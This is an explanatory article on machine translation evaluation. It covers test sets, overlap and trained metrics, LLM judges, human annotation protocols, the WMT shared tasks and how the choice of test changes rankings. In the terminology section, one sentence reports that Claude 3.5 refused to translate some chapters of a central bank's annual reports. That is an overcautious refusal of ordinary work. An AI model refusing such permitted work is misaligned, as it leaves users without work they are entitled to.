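# Public and project-specific test sets in machine translation evaluation, and how leaderboards shape reported progress

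## What a translation test set measures

Machine translation evaluation measures how well software translates one human language into another. It usually uses a test set, which is a collection of source texts, often with human translations, that developers keep out of a system's training data. Developers run the system on the source texts, and people or software score the output. Most claims that one translation system beats another are based on comparing their average scores.

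A public test set is a published set that many teams use to compare results. A project-specific test set (some researchers say "ad hoc") is one that a single team builds for its own content or research question, for instance from a manufacturer's repair manuals. A researcher with a new training method usually wants to know which system is better in general, while a hospital that has to translate discharge letters into Polish wants to know which is better for those letters. The system that does best on a broad mix of texts may not do best on discharge letters.

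### Why there is no answer key

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes the set of correct translations for each input as "large and usually unknown". Translators choose among synonyms, word orders and levels of formality, and many combinations are acceptable. Scoring therefore cannot rely on exact matches. Every method has to estimate how far an output falls short of an acceptable translation.

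Many test sets include a reference translation, usually written by a human, to compare with the system's output. A reference is one of many acceptable translations, and not always the best. In the 2025 round of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, human references reached the top group of statistically tied translations in only six of 15 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

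### From rating committees to shared tests

Early evaluations relied on people alone. The 1966 ALPAC report, an American review of the field, rated translations for intelligibility and fidelity. In the early 1990s the US defence research agency, then called ARPA, compared systems on adequacy (how much of the meaning survives), fluency and comprehension. This was expensive, and results from different sites were not comparable because the committees and texts changed and the criteria were vague. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) called comparisons across sites "a fool's errand" in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*.

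BLEU, proposed as an alternative to human evaluation, is a program that measures how closely a translation resembles one or more reference translations. The references have to be paid for only once, and each evaluation then takes seconds. In a Chinese–English trial, BLEU's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of native English speakers. That figure came from only five sets of translations, and two of those were by humans, which a metric of that time could easily distinguish from machine output.

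NIST, the US standards institute, soon ran yearly evaluations that combined BLEU with human ratings. WMT began a yearly shared task in 2006, and in March 2026 the organisers announced the 21st round of its general translation task (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). WMT has changed its human scoring several times. Raters scored adequacy and fluency on five-point scales in 2006, ranked outputs against each other from 2008, and gave each output a score from 0 to 100, a method called direct assessment, from 2017.

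### One sentence, scored several ways

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) uses the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano* to illustrate the task in WMT's 2025 competition for evaluation methods. Suppose the reference is "We don't speak Italian." and three systems produce the outputs below. Two are acceptable, though one of them is a little roundabout, and the third is wrong.

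| Output | Single words shared with the reference | Word pairs shared | Three-character runs shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| We do not speak Italian. | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 15 of 18 |
| Italian isn't a language we know. | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 26 |
| We don't speak Spanish. | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 10 of 18 |

The word counts treat the full stop as a word and "don't" as a single word. The character counts ignore spaces.

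BLEU is an overlap metric, meaning that it counts words or characters shared with the reference. Its formula is:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_N log p_N)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences (n-grams) that also occur in a reference. A repeated sequence is counted as a match at most as many times as it occurs in a single reference. The weights wₙ are normally equal, and N is normally 4. The brevity penalty, BP, keeps very short outputs from scoring well. It is 1 if the output's length c exceeds the reference length r, and e^(1−r/c) otherwise.

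With N set to 2 for simplicity and no brevity penalty, "We do not speak Italian." scores √(4/6 × 2/5), or about 0.52, and "We don't speak Spanish." scores √(4/5 × 2/4), or about 0.63. The wrong translation scores higher because it has the same contraction as the reference, and BLEU gives the name of the language no more weight than any other word. The roundabout version scores zero. At the usual N of 4, all three score zero because none shares a four-word sequence with the reference. This is one reason developers compute BLEU over a whole test set, adding up the matches from every sentence before dividing.

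Some, but not all, of these accidents even out over many sentences. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn calculated that the phrases in one 18-token output from NIST's 2005 evaluation could be shuffled in at least 40,320 ways without lowering its score. In the same evaluation, the Arabic–English entry that human raters placed first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine-generated phrases and editing the result. BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the adequacy ratings when the entry was included and 87% when it was left out. The remaining six systems were all of one type and had learned from the same data, which suggests that BLEU is a fair guide for comparing similar systems but a poor one for comparing different kinds.

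chrF, the other common overlap metric, compares runs of characters instead of words, by default up to six at a time, and takes account both of how much of the output is in the reference and of how much of the reference is in the output. On the three-character runs in the table, "We do not speak Italian." comes out well ahead of the Spanish version, as it should. The roundabout version still comes last. Character matching forgives small differences in form, such as a contraction or a word ending. It does little for a paraphrase.

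A trained metric is a neural model that has learned to predict human quality ratings. COMET-22, which is widely used, converts the source, the output and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates a score from them. Its training data is mostly direct-assessment scores from WMT's 2017 to 2019 rounds. Since "do not" and "don't" mean the same thing, such a model should rate both Italian versions well and the Spanish one lower. How much lower depends on how harshly past raters scored that kind of mistake. Some trained metrics, such as CometKiwi, need no reference and compare the output with the source alone. Newer ones start from a large language model. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes metrics made by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 on public WMT data.

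An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate a translation, without special training for the task. Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced the best-known version, GEMBA, in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), and it works with or without a reference. The prompt, which *When LLMs Struggle* (2025) reprints, sets a scale from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). *Remedy-R* (2025) distinguishes three variants: GEMBA-DA returns only a score, GEMBA-ESA lists errors before scoring, and GEMBA-MQM imitates a full human error analysis. A capable judge should have no trouble with *Non parliamo italiano*, but on harder material the choice of judge and prompt starts to matter. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) lists the known biases, including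 a preference for the judge's own output and scores that shift with the wording of the prompt.

None of these methods is best at everything. In the 2025 competition, Lavie and colleagues found that judges and metrics built on large language models were best at deciding which of two systems was better overall. But chrF and two other fairly simple reference-based metrics were best at scoring individual segments, the units of text that systems translate and raters score, which range from a sentence to a few paragraphs. The organisers called this result surprising and could not fully explain it.

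### What human annotators do

Researchers check all automatic methods against human ratings. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), one of the two dominant rating protocols, a trained annotator marks every error and labels its category, such as accuracy or style, and its severity. A formula then converts these labels into a score. In the weighting that Freitag and colleagues proposed, the penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5, which separated systems well and kept the ranking stable. For a source sentence that means "We don't speak Italian", the translation "We do not speak Italian." receives no penalty, while "We don't speak Spanish." receives 5 points for one major accuracy error.

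ESA (Error Span Annotation) drops the categories. Annotators mark each faulty span as minor or major, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their own marks in view. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives some English–German examples. A translation missing a speaker label scored 86, one with a wrong verb in "I've entered the burrata dimension" scored 70, and one of a gardening sentence that had cabbages for collards and lard for chard scored 17. An ESA annotator would mark "Spanish" as a major error and presumably score that output near the bottom of the scale, since little else in the sentence carries meaning.

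MQM and ESA treat text length differently. MQM deducts 5 points for a major error whether it ruins a four-word sentence or slightly weakens a long paragraph, and it deducts twice as much from a text that contains the same errors twice. ESA avoids this by using the annotator's own score, which leaves more room for personal judgement.

How carefully annotators work may matter more than which annotation protocol they use. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had professional translators re-examine part of WMT's 2024 English–Russian data, which covered seven systems and a human reference. The translators used a more detailed protocol and took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment, against 34 seconds in the official ESA annotation. They found 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 in the official annotation. The official 0-to-100 scores separated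 the eight sets of translations into two distinguishable groups, while the translators' scores separated them into seven. A separate in-house group that used ordinary ESA, but took longer over it, found 3.34 errors per segment and six groups, so most of the gain did not come from the new protocol. The study covers only one language pair, but it suggests that systems reported as tied may differ in ways that more careful annotation would detect.

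Showing annotators several translations of the same text side by side can reduce both annotation time and disagreement. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this on English–Japanese in *Contrastive ESA*, using anchored scores (85 to 100, for example, means the translation conveys the complete meaning and needs little or no proofreading). Showing three outputs at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and annotators disagreed somewhat less.

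### Public or private, general or matched

Whether a test set is public or private is separate from whether it is general or matched to a particular use, although people often talk as if "public" meant "general" and "private" meant "relevant to us". Who can see the set affects whether a system could have been trained on its texts. Whether a result will carry over to the intended use depends partly on how closely the texts match it.

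All four combinations exist or easily could. WMT's general-task sets are public and general, as are FLORES+ and WMT24++, which are both massively multilingual. In *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task of the Open Language Data*, Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025) invited researchers to extend these two collections. Public sets can also be specialised. Alongside its general task, the 2026 conference had tasks on terminology and video subtitles (WMT, 2026). A translation agency might keep a private but general set of news, chat and speech to screen new systems. The hospital's discharge letters would be private and matched to the project. Most project-specific sets are probably of this last kind, though a team can also publish its set without making the texts any more general.

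A test set can also start out unseen and later become public, as WMT's texts do after the organisers hand them out to participants. The texts still cover the same material, but later systems are more likely to have trained on them.

### Test set, metric, shared task, leaderboard

In everyday use, people also confuse the terms "test set", "metric", "shared task" and "leaderboard". A test set is a collection of texts, and a metric is a procedure that turns a system's output into a number. In a shared task, all teams translate the same new texts by a deadline and the organisers score the results. In 2026, WMT released its texts on 18 June and accepted translations until 2 July. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores on a fixed test set and metric. It typically has no closing date, so teams can keep submitting.

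In the 2025 round of WMT, the ranking of systems on the same test set changed with the scoring method. In August the organisers ranked the submissions with automatic metrics, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. They warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that this method might favour systems that generate several candidate translations and use a quality score to choose among them. Kocmi and colleagues report that in the later human evaluation, Shy-hunyuan-MT did considerably worse than the top-rated systems, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall. For 2026 the organisers decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

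## How the main public test sets are made

WMT's organisers replace the test set of their general translation task every year, while other public test sets stay the same for years. WMT25, the 2025 round, covered 30 language pairs, or 31 if Serbian's two scripts are counted separately. It compared 60 systems, 36 submitted by participating teams and 24, mostly large language models, added by the organisers. People ranked the systems in 16 of the pairs, and the other pairs had only automatic scores.

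### How WMT25 went from source texts to a ranking

If the test texts were in a system's training data, a high score may partly reflect memorisation. The organisers therefore looked for material too recent to have been included. The news articles came from February 2025, the posts from the social network Mastodon from March and April, and the English literary text was a story that an amateur writer posted online in April. Kocmi and colleagues could not do this for every text. The two Japanese stories date from 1938 and 1942 and had only recently appeared in a digital archive, so a model might have been trained on copies from elsewhere. The organisers also used only texts originally written in the source language, because the traits of translated prose (known as translationese) can distort scores.

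For each source language, the organisers aimed for about 9,000 words in each domain, or type of text, and for segments of around 100 words. They kept the domains similar in size so that none would dominate the average. Most systems translating from English received news, fiction, speech and social media posts, about 37,000 words in total. In the news, speech and social domains, the organisers kept the texts that a model predicted would be hardest to translate, since strong systems make too few errors on easy ones.

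Domains with equal word counts can still differ in variety. The English speech domain had 62 segments from 62 video clips, while the fiction domain had 85 segments, all from the first two chapters of one story. A system that happened to suit that writer's style would have had an advantage in a quarter of the English test.

Professional agencies then translated the texts, following a common brief. Reference-based metrics depend on the quality of these translations, and hard source texts are hard for human translators too. Different sponsors paid for different languages and used different agencies, so quality may vary by language. The organisers had two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, score the references. The Russian and Icelandic references received the lowest average scores, 69.7 and 72.9 out of 100. Human annotators later placed the Russian reference in the third group of statistically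 tied translations, which fits its low score. But they ranked the Icelandic reference alone in first place, 20 points ahead of the best system, which contradicts the judges' assessment.

Submission was blind, so teams had to translate the texts before the references became public and could not train on them. During the same period, the organisers collected the language models' translations, using the same basic prompt for every model and asking for whole documents at once. If a model lost the paragraph breaks, they had it translate the document paragraph by paragraph. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of documents without needing this, but Llama 3.1 8B only 27%. A uniform prompt keeps the organisers from favouring a model by tuning its instructions, though Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that it may disadvantage models trained on their own translation prompts.

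While submissions were open, a leaderboard showed all entries anonymously so that nobody could publicise a ranking based on automatic metrics before the human evaluation. The 36 teams made 96 submissions, and after the deadline each team had a week to name one as its primary submission. This rule prevented teams from entering several variants and advertising whichever one the annotators liked best, though a team could still have used the leaderboard to choose its primary entry.

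Annotators could not read everything, so they saw only systems selected using automatic metrics. The target was 18 systems per language pair. Eight places went to the best systems in the constrained track, which is limited to models with at most 20 billion parameters and publicly released weights. This gave smaller teams a fair chance of a human evaluation. But a system that people would have rated highly could be excluded before anyone read its output if it scored poorly on the metrics.

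The organisers also halved the number of texts, keeping those that systems had translated most differently, because annotating nearly identical translations does little to separate the systems. Each remaining translation then received two annotations, mostly with ESA, which determined the official ranking. Human judgement is the main protection against a metric's biases, but its consistency varied by language. On texts that every annotator for a language had to score, the correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic.

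### Test sets that anyone can use at any time

After the evaluation, the WMT25 organisers published the sources, references, submissions and human scores. Anyone could then run a system on the texts as often as they liked, with access to the references. WMT recommends using its past test sets for development. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe testing their methods on WMT25 and WMT24++ before entering the 2026 round.

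In November 2026, *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its new translation models, also gave WMT26 scores for those models and their competitors. Such a comparison may use the same texts and systems as a shared task, but it has no deadline or independent organiser, and the developer chooses the metric.

Three other public sets were static from the start.

| Test set | Source texts | Size | Languages | Age | References public? |
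|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT25 | News, fiction, speech, social posts and, for some pairs, dialogue or school exercises | About 9,000 words per domain | 30 pairs, from English, Czech or Japanese | Mostly early 2025 | Yes, since the evaluation |
| FLORES+ | English sentences from Wikimedia sites | 997 development and 1,012 test sentences | More than 200, in any combination | First published in 2021 | Yes |
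| WMT24++ | The English texts of WMT's 2024 round | 998 segments per pair | From English into 55 languages and dialects | Texts from the 2024 round, extended set from 2025 | Yes |
| BOUQuET | Short paragraphs written for the purpose in eight languages other than English | About 2,000 sentences | The eight source languages, English and a growing number of others | First published in 2025 | Mostly, with one part held back |

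FLORES+ began as FLORES-101, which researchers at Facebook published in 2021. They took English sentences from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikijunior (a collection of children's books) and had professionals translate them into 100 other languages. A year later, the company, by then called Meta, extended the collection to about 200 languages as FLORES-200. A volunteer group, the Open Language Data Initiative, now maintains it as FLORES+, adding languages and correcting mistakes. In 2024, for example, researchers published corrections to the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Tsonga and Zulu translations. Such corrections make the test fairer, but scores on the old and new versions are not strictly comparable.

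Every FLORES sentence exists in every language the set covers, so any two of those languages can be paired to make a test. Tencent used 33 of the languages and tested all 33 × 32 = 1,056 directions, while WMT26 had 23 directions. For many of Tencent's directions, no other public test exists. The drawback is that all the texts were originally written in English. A test from Zulu into Thai uses a Zulu translation as its source and a Thai translation of the same English sentence as its reference, so it is weak evidence of how well a system handles what Zulu speakers write themselves.

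WMT24++ reuses the English fiction, news, speech and social media texts from WMT's 2024 round. A team mostly at Google commissioned translations into 46 more languages and dialects and had people correct most of the existing references. WMT24++ has longer passages and more informal language than FLORES+, but it only tests translation out of English.

Meta also created BOUQuET, in response to the dominance of English. Linguists wrote its paragraphs from scratch in languages such as Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, covering several domains and levels of formality. Because the texts were new, they could not have been in any training data before their release, but they can be once they are online. The set includes English translations, and volunteers can extend it by translating from whichever of the available languages they know best.

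Keeping a test set fixed lets developers follow progress over time. On 64 of the less widely used FLORES languages, paired with Chinese, Tencent's largest model scored 91.5 out of 100 on the company's own LLM-based metric, while its predecessor scored 63.9 on the same sentences. A system that scored 85 in WMT25 and 88 in WMT26 might not have improved, because the texts, competitors and annotators would have changed. A yearly set is therefore better for ranking that year's systems, while a fixed set is better for comparing a system with its predecessor, as long as the new version has not learned the answers.

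### What changed in WMT26

WMT (2026) announced a new kind of task for that year's round, in which every text would come with instructions on how to translate it. The instructions might specify a formal or informal tone, supply a glossary, require valid output in a format such as HTML, or tell the system to keep a writer's internet slang and drawn-out spellings. Ignoring an instruction counted as a translation error. In reply to a participant on the conference's mailing list, Kocmi (2026) wrote that the instructions would not substantially alter the format or presentation of the source text. Systems that cannot read instructions could still compete, he said, but following the instructions would improve the human scores because annotators would see them too. This brings the test closer to how people use language models. It also makes a low score harder to interpret, since the system may have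 misread the text or only failed to follow an instruction.

The organisers also switched the human evaluation to contrastive ESA, which shows annotators several translations side by side. In their English–Japanese trial, Zouhar and colleagues found that annotators worked more slowly and disagreed more with four translations on the screen than with three. A translation's position on the screen made very little difference, but translations scored slightly lower when a stronger one appeared next to them.

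The organisers planned for people to evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, so that metrics would no longer decide which systems reached the annotators. They made this affordable with dynamic sampling, which gives more annotations to systems that are doing well. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. In one, annotators first score a few outputs from every system. A program then repeatedly picks the next system to evaluate, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With 20 systems, the leader would receive about 28% of these further annotations and the last system 1.4%, compared with 5% each under an equal split.

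They tested the method by replaying 37 earlier WMT evaluations, each time using only part of the human scores and comparing the resulting ranking with the full one. Their measure of agreement gave the most weight to the top places, with 1 as a perfect match. Ranking-based sampling averaged 0.951 and equal sampling 0.924. The gain is modest, and it makes the lower ranks less accurate. A system's fifteenth place, for example, is less certain than it would have been if the same number of annotations had been divided equally.

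The researchers also warn that annotators may become stricter as the translations they see improve during the evaluation. Side-by-side display could add to this, because strong systems would more often appear next to each other. The replayed evaluations used only existing scores, so they could not show such an effect. WMT26 was the first large live use of the method.

### References without a human translator

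WMT26 also changed how references were made. The organisers encouraged translators to post-edit, which means correcting machine output instead of translating from scratch. Many language pairs had no human reference, so researchers built pseudo-references, which are machine translations used in place of human ones.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team produced translations for sixteen language pairs, ten of which had no human reference. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with up to five prompts each, giving 26 combinations of model and prompt. The team scored every candidate with three metrics that need no reference. A program then selected one translation per document, and GPT-5.5 edited it where necessary. With no references to check against, the team adjusted the selection rules using human scores from WMT25.

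The metrics sometimes scored fluent text in the wrong language higher than a correct translation. When the human scores for WMT26 came out, Kanojia and colleagues could check the quality of their pseudo-references. These were on a par with the best participating systems where the program had kept a translation by one of the leading models, but up to 17 ESA points worse elsewhere. Scoring systems against a reference that is worse than their own output can penalise correct translations.

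Human post-editing seems safer, but automatic metrics may favour the references it produces. FACET, an automatic metric entered in WMT26's competition for evaluation methods, gave post-edited references an average rank of 1.3 among all translations, compared with 13.3 for references that people had written from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) leaves open whether the post-edited references ranked higher because they were more polished or because of some other bias in the metric, which only human judgements could settle. The two kinds of reference also came mostly from different language pairs. One possible explanation is that post-edited text keeps some of the machine's wording, and that automatic metrics score such wording highly.

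The origin of the references matters most to people who use the test set later. Annotators produced WMT26's official ranking by judging each translation against the source, but Tencent's scores on the same texts came from metrics that compare outputs with a reference. Tencent left out three of the 23 language pairs, so at least seven of the remaining 20 had no human reference. If it used the published pseudo-references for those pairs, its scores partly measure how closely a system's output matches that of other language models.

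### What a common test makes possible

The clearest benefit of a standard test is that results are comparable. When two teams report scores on their own test sets, a difference may come from the texts, the references or the scoring. A shared task keeps all three the same, and neither team controls them.

WMT also spreads out work that few teams could do alone. The reported times for the 14 WMT25 pairs that used ESA add up to about 2,100 hours of annotation. Universities, companies and language institutes shared the translation and annotation. Collecting translations from 14 language models for the main test cost around $410, most of it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other researchers can study narrower questions at the same event by contributing test suites, which are sets of items written to test particular phenomena. These suites added 72,449 segments in 2025. The 2026 programme, as listed by Machine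 Translate's *WMT26*, includes papers on test suites for Korean video games, German legal terms and gender bias in translations from Turkish.

Publishing the data lets outsiders check the results, which matters because some organisers have a stake in them. Cohere employed WMT25's lead organiser and had its Command A model in the competition. Command A was also one of the two LLM judges in the automatic ranking, and Cohere employees annotated the English–Italian translations. None of this shows that the ranking was unfair, but anyone who suspects it was can rescore the published translations. Popov and colleagues were able to re-annotate the 2024 English–Russian translations because WMT had released them.

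Researchers also use the human scores to test automatic metrics. Wu and colleagues took around 200 WMT25 texts in each of two language pairs, with eight translations of each text, and checked how well different methods reproduced the human ranking. The best trained metric had rank correlations of only 0.05 for English–Chinese and 0.09 for English–Russian, where 0 is no better than chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing translations two at a time, reached 0.22 and 0.31. The team then used it to choose among candidate translations for its WMT26 entry. Published judgements therefore help researchers find better metrics and competitors learn what WMT's annotators like.

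### What a common test decides in advance

Anyone who uses a public test set accepts its makers' choices, including which languages it covers. Every language pair in WMT25 and WMT26 has English, Czech, Japanese or Chinese as its source, and none has English as its target. English is the source in 19 of the 23 WMT26 pairs. The hospital that wants its discharge letters in Polish would find no Polish in either round. It could use FLORES+ or WMT24++, which both include Polish, but neither contains text resembling a discharge letter.

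This gap is partly deliberate. Kocmi and colleagues list medicine, law and patents among the areas a general test could cover, but they chose news, fiction, speech, social posts and educational texts because annotators can judge these without specialist knowledge. A mistranslated drug dose may look fluent to a reader with no medical training. This choice makes a large human evaluation feasible, but it excludes the texts on which some users most need evidence.

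The brief also defines what counts as a good translation. Translators have to decide how formal to be, whether to reproduce a writer's spelling mistakes, and how much to explain to foreign readers. If they all follow the same brief, the references are more consistent, but a system that makes a different and equally sensible choice can lose points. In WMT26, these decisions can vary from text to text, and the systems receive them in their instructions. The organisers still make the decisions, so a company whose customers expect informal German, for example, would have to check whether the test ever required it.

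## Choosing a test set that matches the decision

A test set score is an average over the texts in the set, so it applies to another use only to the extent that the use involves the same kinds of text in similar proportions. Few organisations translate news, fiction, speech and social media posts in the roughly equal amounts that WMT25 used for most language pairs with English as the source.

### How the mix of texts changes the winner

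Suppose a manufacturer has to choose between two translation systems. System A scores 90 out of 100 on news and 60 on manuals, while System B scores 85 on news and 75 on manuals. If n is the share of news in the texts, their averages are:

A = 90n + 60(1 − n) = 60 + 30n

B = 85n + 75(1 − n) = 75 + 10n

| Share of news | Share of manuals | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90 | 85 |
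| 75% | 25% | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 75 | 80 |
| 20% | 80% | 66 | 77 |

System A wins on a test that contains only news. But if the manufacturer translates 20% company news and 80% manuals, System B is 11 points better. The two tie when news makes up 75% of the texts, so a rough count of the manufacturer's texts is enough if it shows that news is far below that share. At 70%, System B would lead by only one point, and the manufacturer could reasonably choose based on price or speed.

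The calculation assumes that a point on news is worth as much as a point on manuals. This is doubtful for overlap metrics such as BLEU, whose typical scores vary widely from one kind of text to another. The calculation also assumes that every text matters equally. Only a few lines of a hospital's discharge letter may concern medication, but a mistranslated dose could do more harm than all the other errors together. The hospital could give those lines extra weight, or reject any system that makes a serious error in them, whatever its average score.

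Users can reweight some public results in this way. A subtitling company, for example, could look only at WMT's scores for the speech domain. Reweighting doesn't help when the test set contains none of the text the user needs to translate, such as discharge letters.

### Systems outside their training domain

Domain mismatch is a difference in topic, genre, style or formality between the texts a system has learned from and the texts it has to translate. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained separate German–English systems on five collections: laws, medical documents, software texts, translations of the Koran, and subtitles. They tested each system on all five. The neural system trained on medical documents scored 39.4 BLEU on medical text, 3.9 on laws and 1.4 on subtitles.

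The failures were easy to miss because the output was often fluent. For the German sentence meaning "Look around you", the system trained on software text produced "Switches to paused", and the system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." A reader who knew no German would have had no reason to suspect the second translation.

The choice of test also affected which technology looked better. Neural systems had recently overtaken older statistical ones on public benchmarks, but the statistical system scored higher in 17 of the 20 combinations where the training and test domains differed.

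Koehn and Knowles chose domains that were unusually far apart, and modern language models are trained on far more varied text. *Salute the Classic* (2024) repeated the experiment with Llama 2, a general-purpose model from Meta, and found smaller but still serious losses. On legal text, the version fine-tuned on the Koran scored about 40 BLEU points below the one fine-tuned on laws, which scored 62. Some errors were subtle. The medical version translated *Tatort* (crime scene) as "scene of the accident", and the software version translated the foil packaging of some pipettes as a "slide pack".

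A larger Llama 2 model trained on all five domains did better than every specialist except the Koran one, which it trailed by 0.3 points. Broad training can therefore remove much of the problem for the domains it includes. However, the test texts came from the same five collections as the training texts, so the result is weak evidence about how the model would perform on a new domain.

### How the order changes between tasks

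Recent systems seldom fail as completely as those of 2017, but their order can still change from one task to another. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, compared Cohere's new translation model with open models and commercial services on several tasks. These are some of their results:

| System | General texts (WMT26) | Glossary terms | Long document | Structured files |
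|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 89.7 | 48.9 | 93.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 81.6 | 91.2 | 20.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 81.6 | 87.0 | 19.5 | 59.4 |
| DeepL NextGen | 81.4 | 47.8 | 56.5 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5 | 92.1 | 19.4 | 95.1 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 38.1 | 21.3 | 48.8 |

Google's open model Gemma scored lower than four of these systems on general texts, but it had the highest score of all the systems compared for glossary terms and structured files. DeepL did best on the long document but was near the bottom for glossary terms.

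The authors work for Cohere, which sells one of the systems, and they disclose that the lead author also helps organise WMT's general task. They limited the comparison to models with fewer than a trillion parameters, where the size is known. Cohere's model came first only on general texts, so at least the other three columns do not seem to have been chosen to favour it.

Each column uses a different metric, so a 90 in one and a 50 in another cannot be compared:

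- For general texts, an LLM judge rated accuracy and fluency without a reference.
- The glossary score is the share of terms that appeared in the required form. It ignores the rest of the translation. All systems had the same setup, with the glossary supplied alongside the text, which may have put services that expect glossaries through a separate feature at a disadvantage.
- The long-document score comes from xCOMET, a trained metric. The test had only one source text, of about 9,900 words, which each system translated into nine languages.
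- The structured files were in formats such as JSON, which stores text in labelled fields. The score mostly reflects whether the file still worked and whether the right fields were translated. Some of the material resembled Cohere's training data.

DeepL's lead on the long document is therefore little more than a reason to test it on more long documents. Kocmi and colleagues could not tell whether DeepL had split the text before translating it. Whether it did matters to a researcher who wants to know how well models handle long texts, but not to a customer who would use the same service.

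Results for different languages are easier to interpret because the test and metric stay the same. On WMT26, DeepL scored 82.3 for European languages and 80.0 for languages of the Middle East and Asia, while Gemma scored 73.5 and 88.4. DeepL is ahead overall because European languages make up about 60% of the average. If a company translated equal amounts into each group, their averages would be nearly equal. If it translated mainly into Asian languages, Gemma would be better on these figures.

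Tencent's tests produced an even larger reversal. In *Hy-MT3*, Gemma 4 31B scored 80.0 on WMT26, and iFlytek Translator, a Chinese commercial service, scored 60.3. For translation between Mandarin and five other languages used in China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, Gemma scored 50.7 and iFlytek 76.8. A buyer who needed Tibetan and relied on WMT26 would probably have rejected the better system.

A change of metric can make rankings on different test sets even harder to compare. In the Cohere comparison, Google Translate came third of 14 entries on WMT24++ with xCOMET, but 14th of 16 on WMT26 with the LLM judge. The two tests also differ in their texts and languages, and WMT24++ is easier, so these rankings cannot show which difference mattered most.

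### Terminology in financial documents

A general test may accept several translations of a term even when a company needs the same one every time. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of this requirement in two settings. In one, participants received single sentences from the software company SAP's help pages, usually with one or two glossary entries each. In the other, they received chapters from the annual reports of Hong Kong's monetary authority, which ran to 2,000 words and came with glossaries of up to 1,000 entries.

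The top systems used more than 97% of the required terms in the software sentences, but most systems used between 70% and 80% in the financial documents. A buyer who looked only at the software sentences might conclude that terminology was a solved problem.

The ranking of the four systems that took part in both settings, including the organisers' baseline, also changed. Cohere's CommandAWMT was last of the four on sentences, at 79.9%, and first on documents, at 83.6%. MeGuMa fell from 97.4% on sentences to 79.5% on documents, where its score is the average of two very different results, 96.6% into Chinese and 62.4% into English.

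Document length is only one possible explanation, because the subject, languages, glossary size and scoring formula also changed. One team used a different underlying model for the documents because its first choice, Claude 3.5, refused to translate some of them. The comparison shows that a result on software sentences may not carry over to financial reports, but not why.

Even a test on the right texts can mislead if it measures only one requirement. On the software sentences, the systems laniqo and o3-term-guide used almost the same share of the required terms, 99.3% and 99.1%. But laniqo's translations were much less similar to the reference translations overall, scoring 61.7 on a version of chrF, compared with 71.0 for o3-term-guide.

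The test should also give the system the same help it will have in use, such as a glossary. Without a glossary, TiUTermV1 had a slightly higher chrF score than o3-term-guide, 64.4 to 63.6. With one, o3-term-guide led by 71.0 to 68.9. A company that maintains a glossary should therefore include it in the test. A company without one also has to find the terms, which the title of the 2026 findings paper suggests is harder than using them, "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them" (listed in Machine Translate's conference programme).

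### What FLORES+ fails to represent

A test that covers many languages does not necessarily represent what speakers of each language write. In *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) described the translation of the FLORES sentences from English as carefully controlled. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) checked the translations in four languages by having a native speaker of each review 50 sentences.

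The reviewers accepted 34 of the Japanese translations as correct, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and only one in Jinghpaw, a language spoken in northern Myanmar. One English sentence described police asking protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic was building up. In the Jinghpaw version, the police told people to organise the houses that were blocking the way. A system that translated the original correctly would lose points when scored against that reference.

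Some of the source texts were also a poor fit. Jinghpaw has no widely accepted word for a pit stop in motor racing, and no native word for spring, since the region does not have four seasons. A test with many such sentences partly measures how a system handles foreign concepts, which may matter little to someone translating local conversations.

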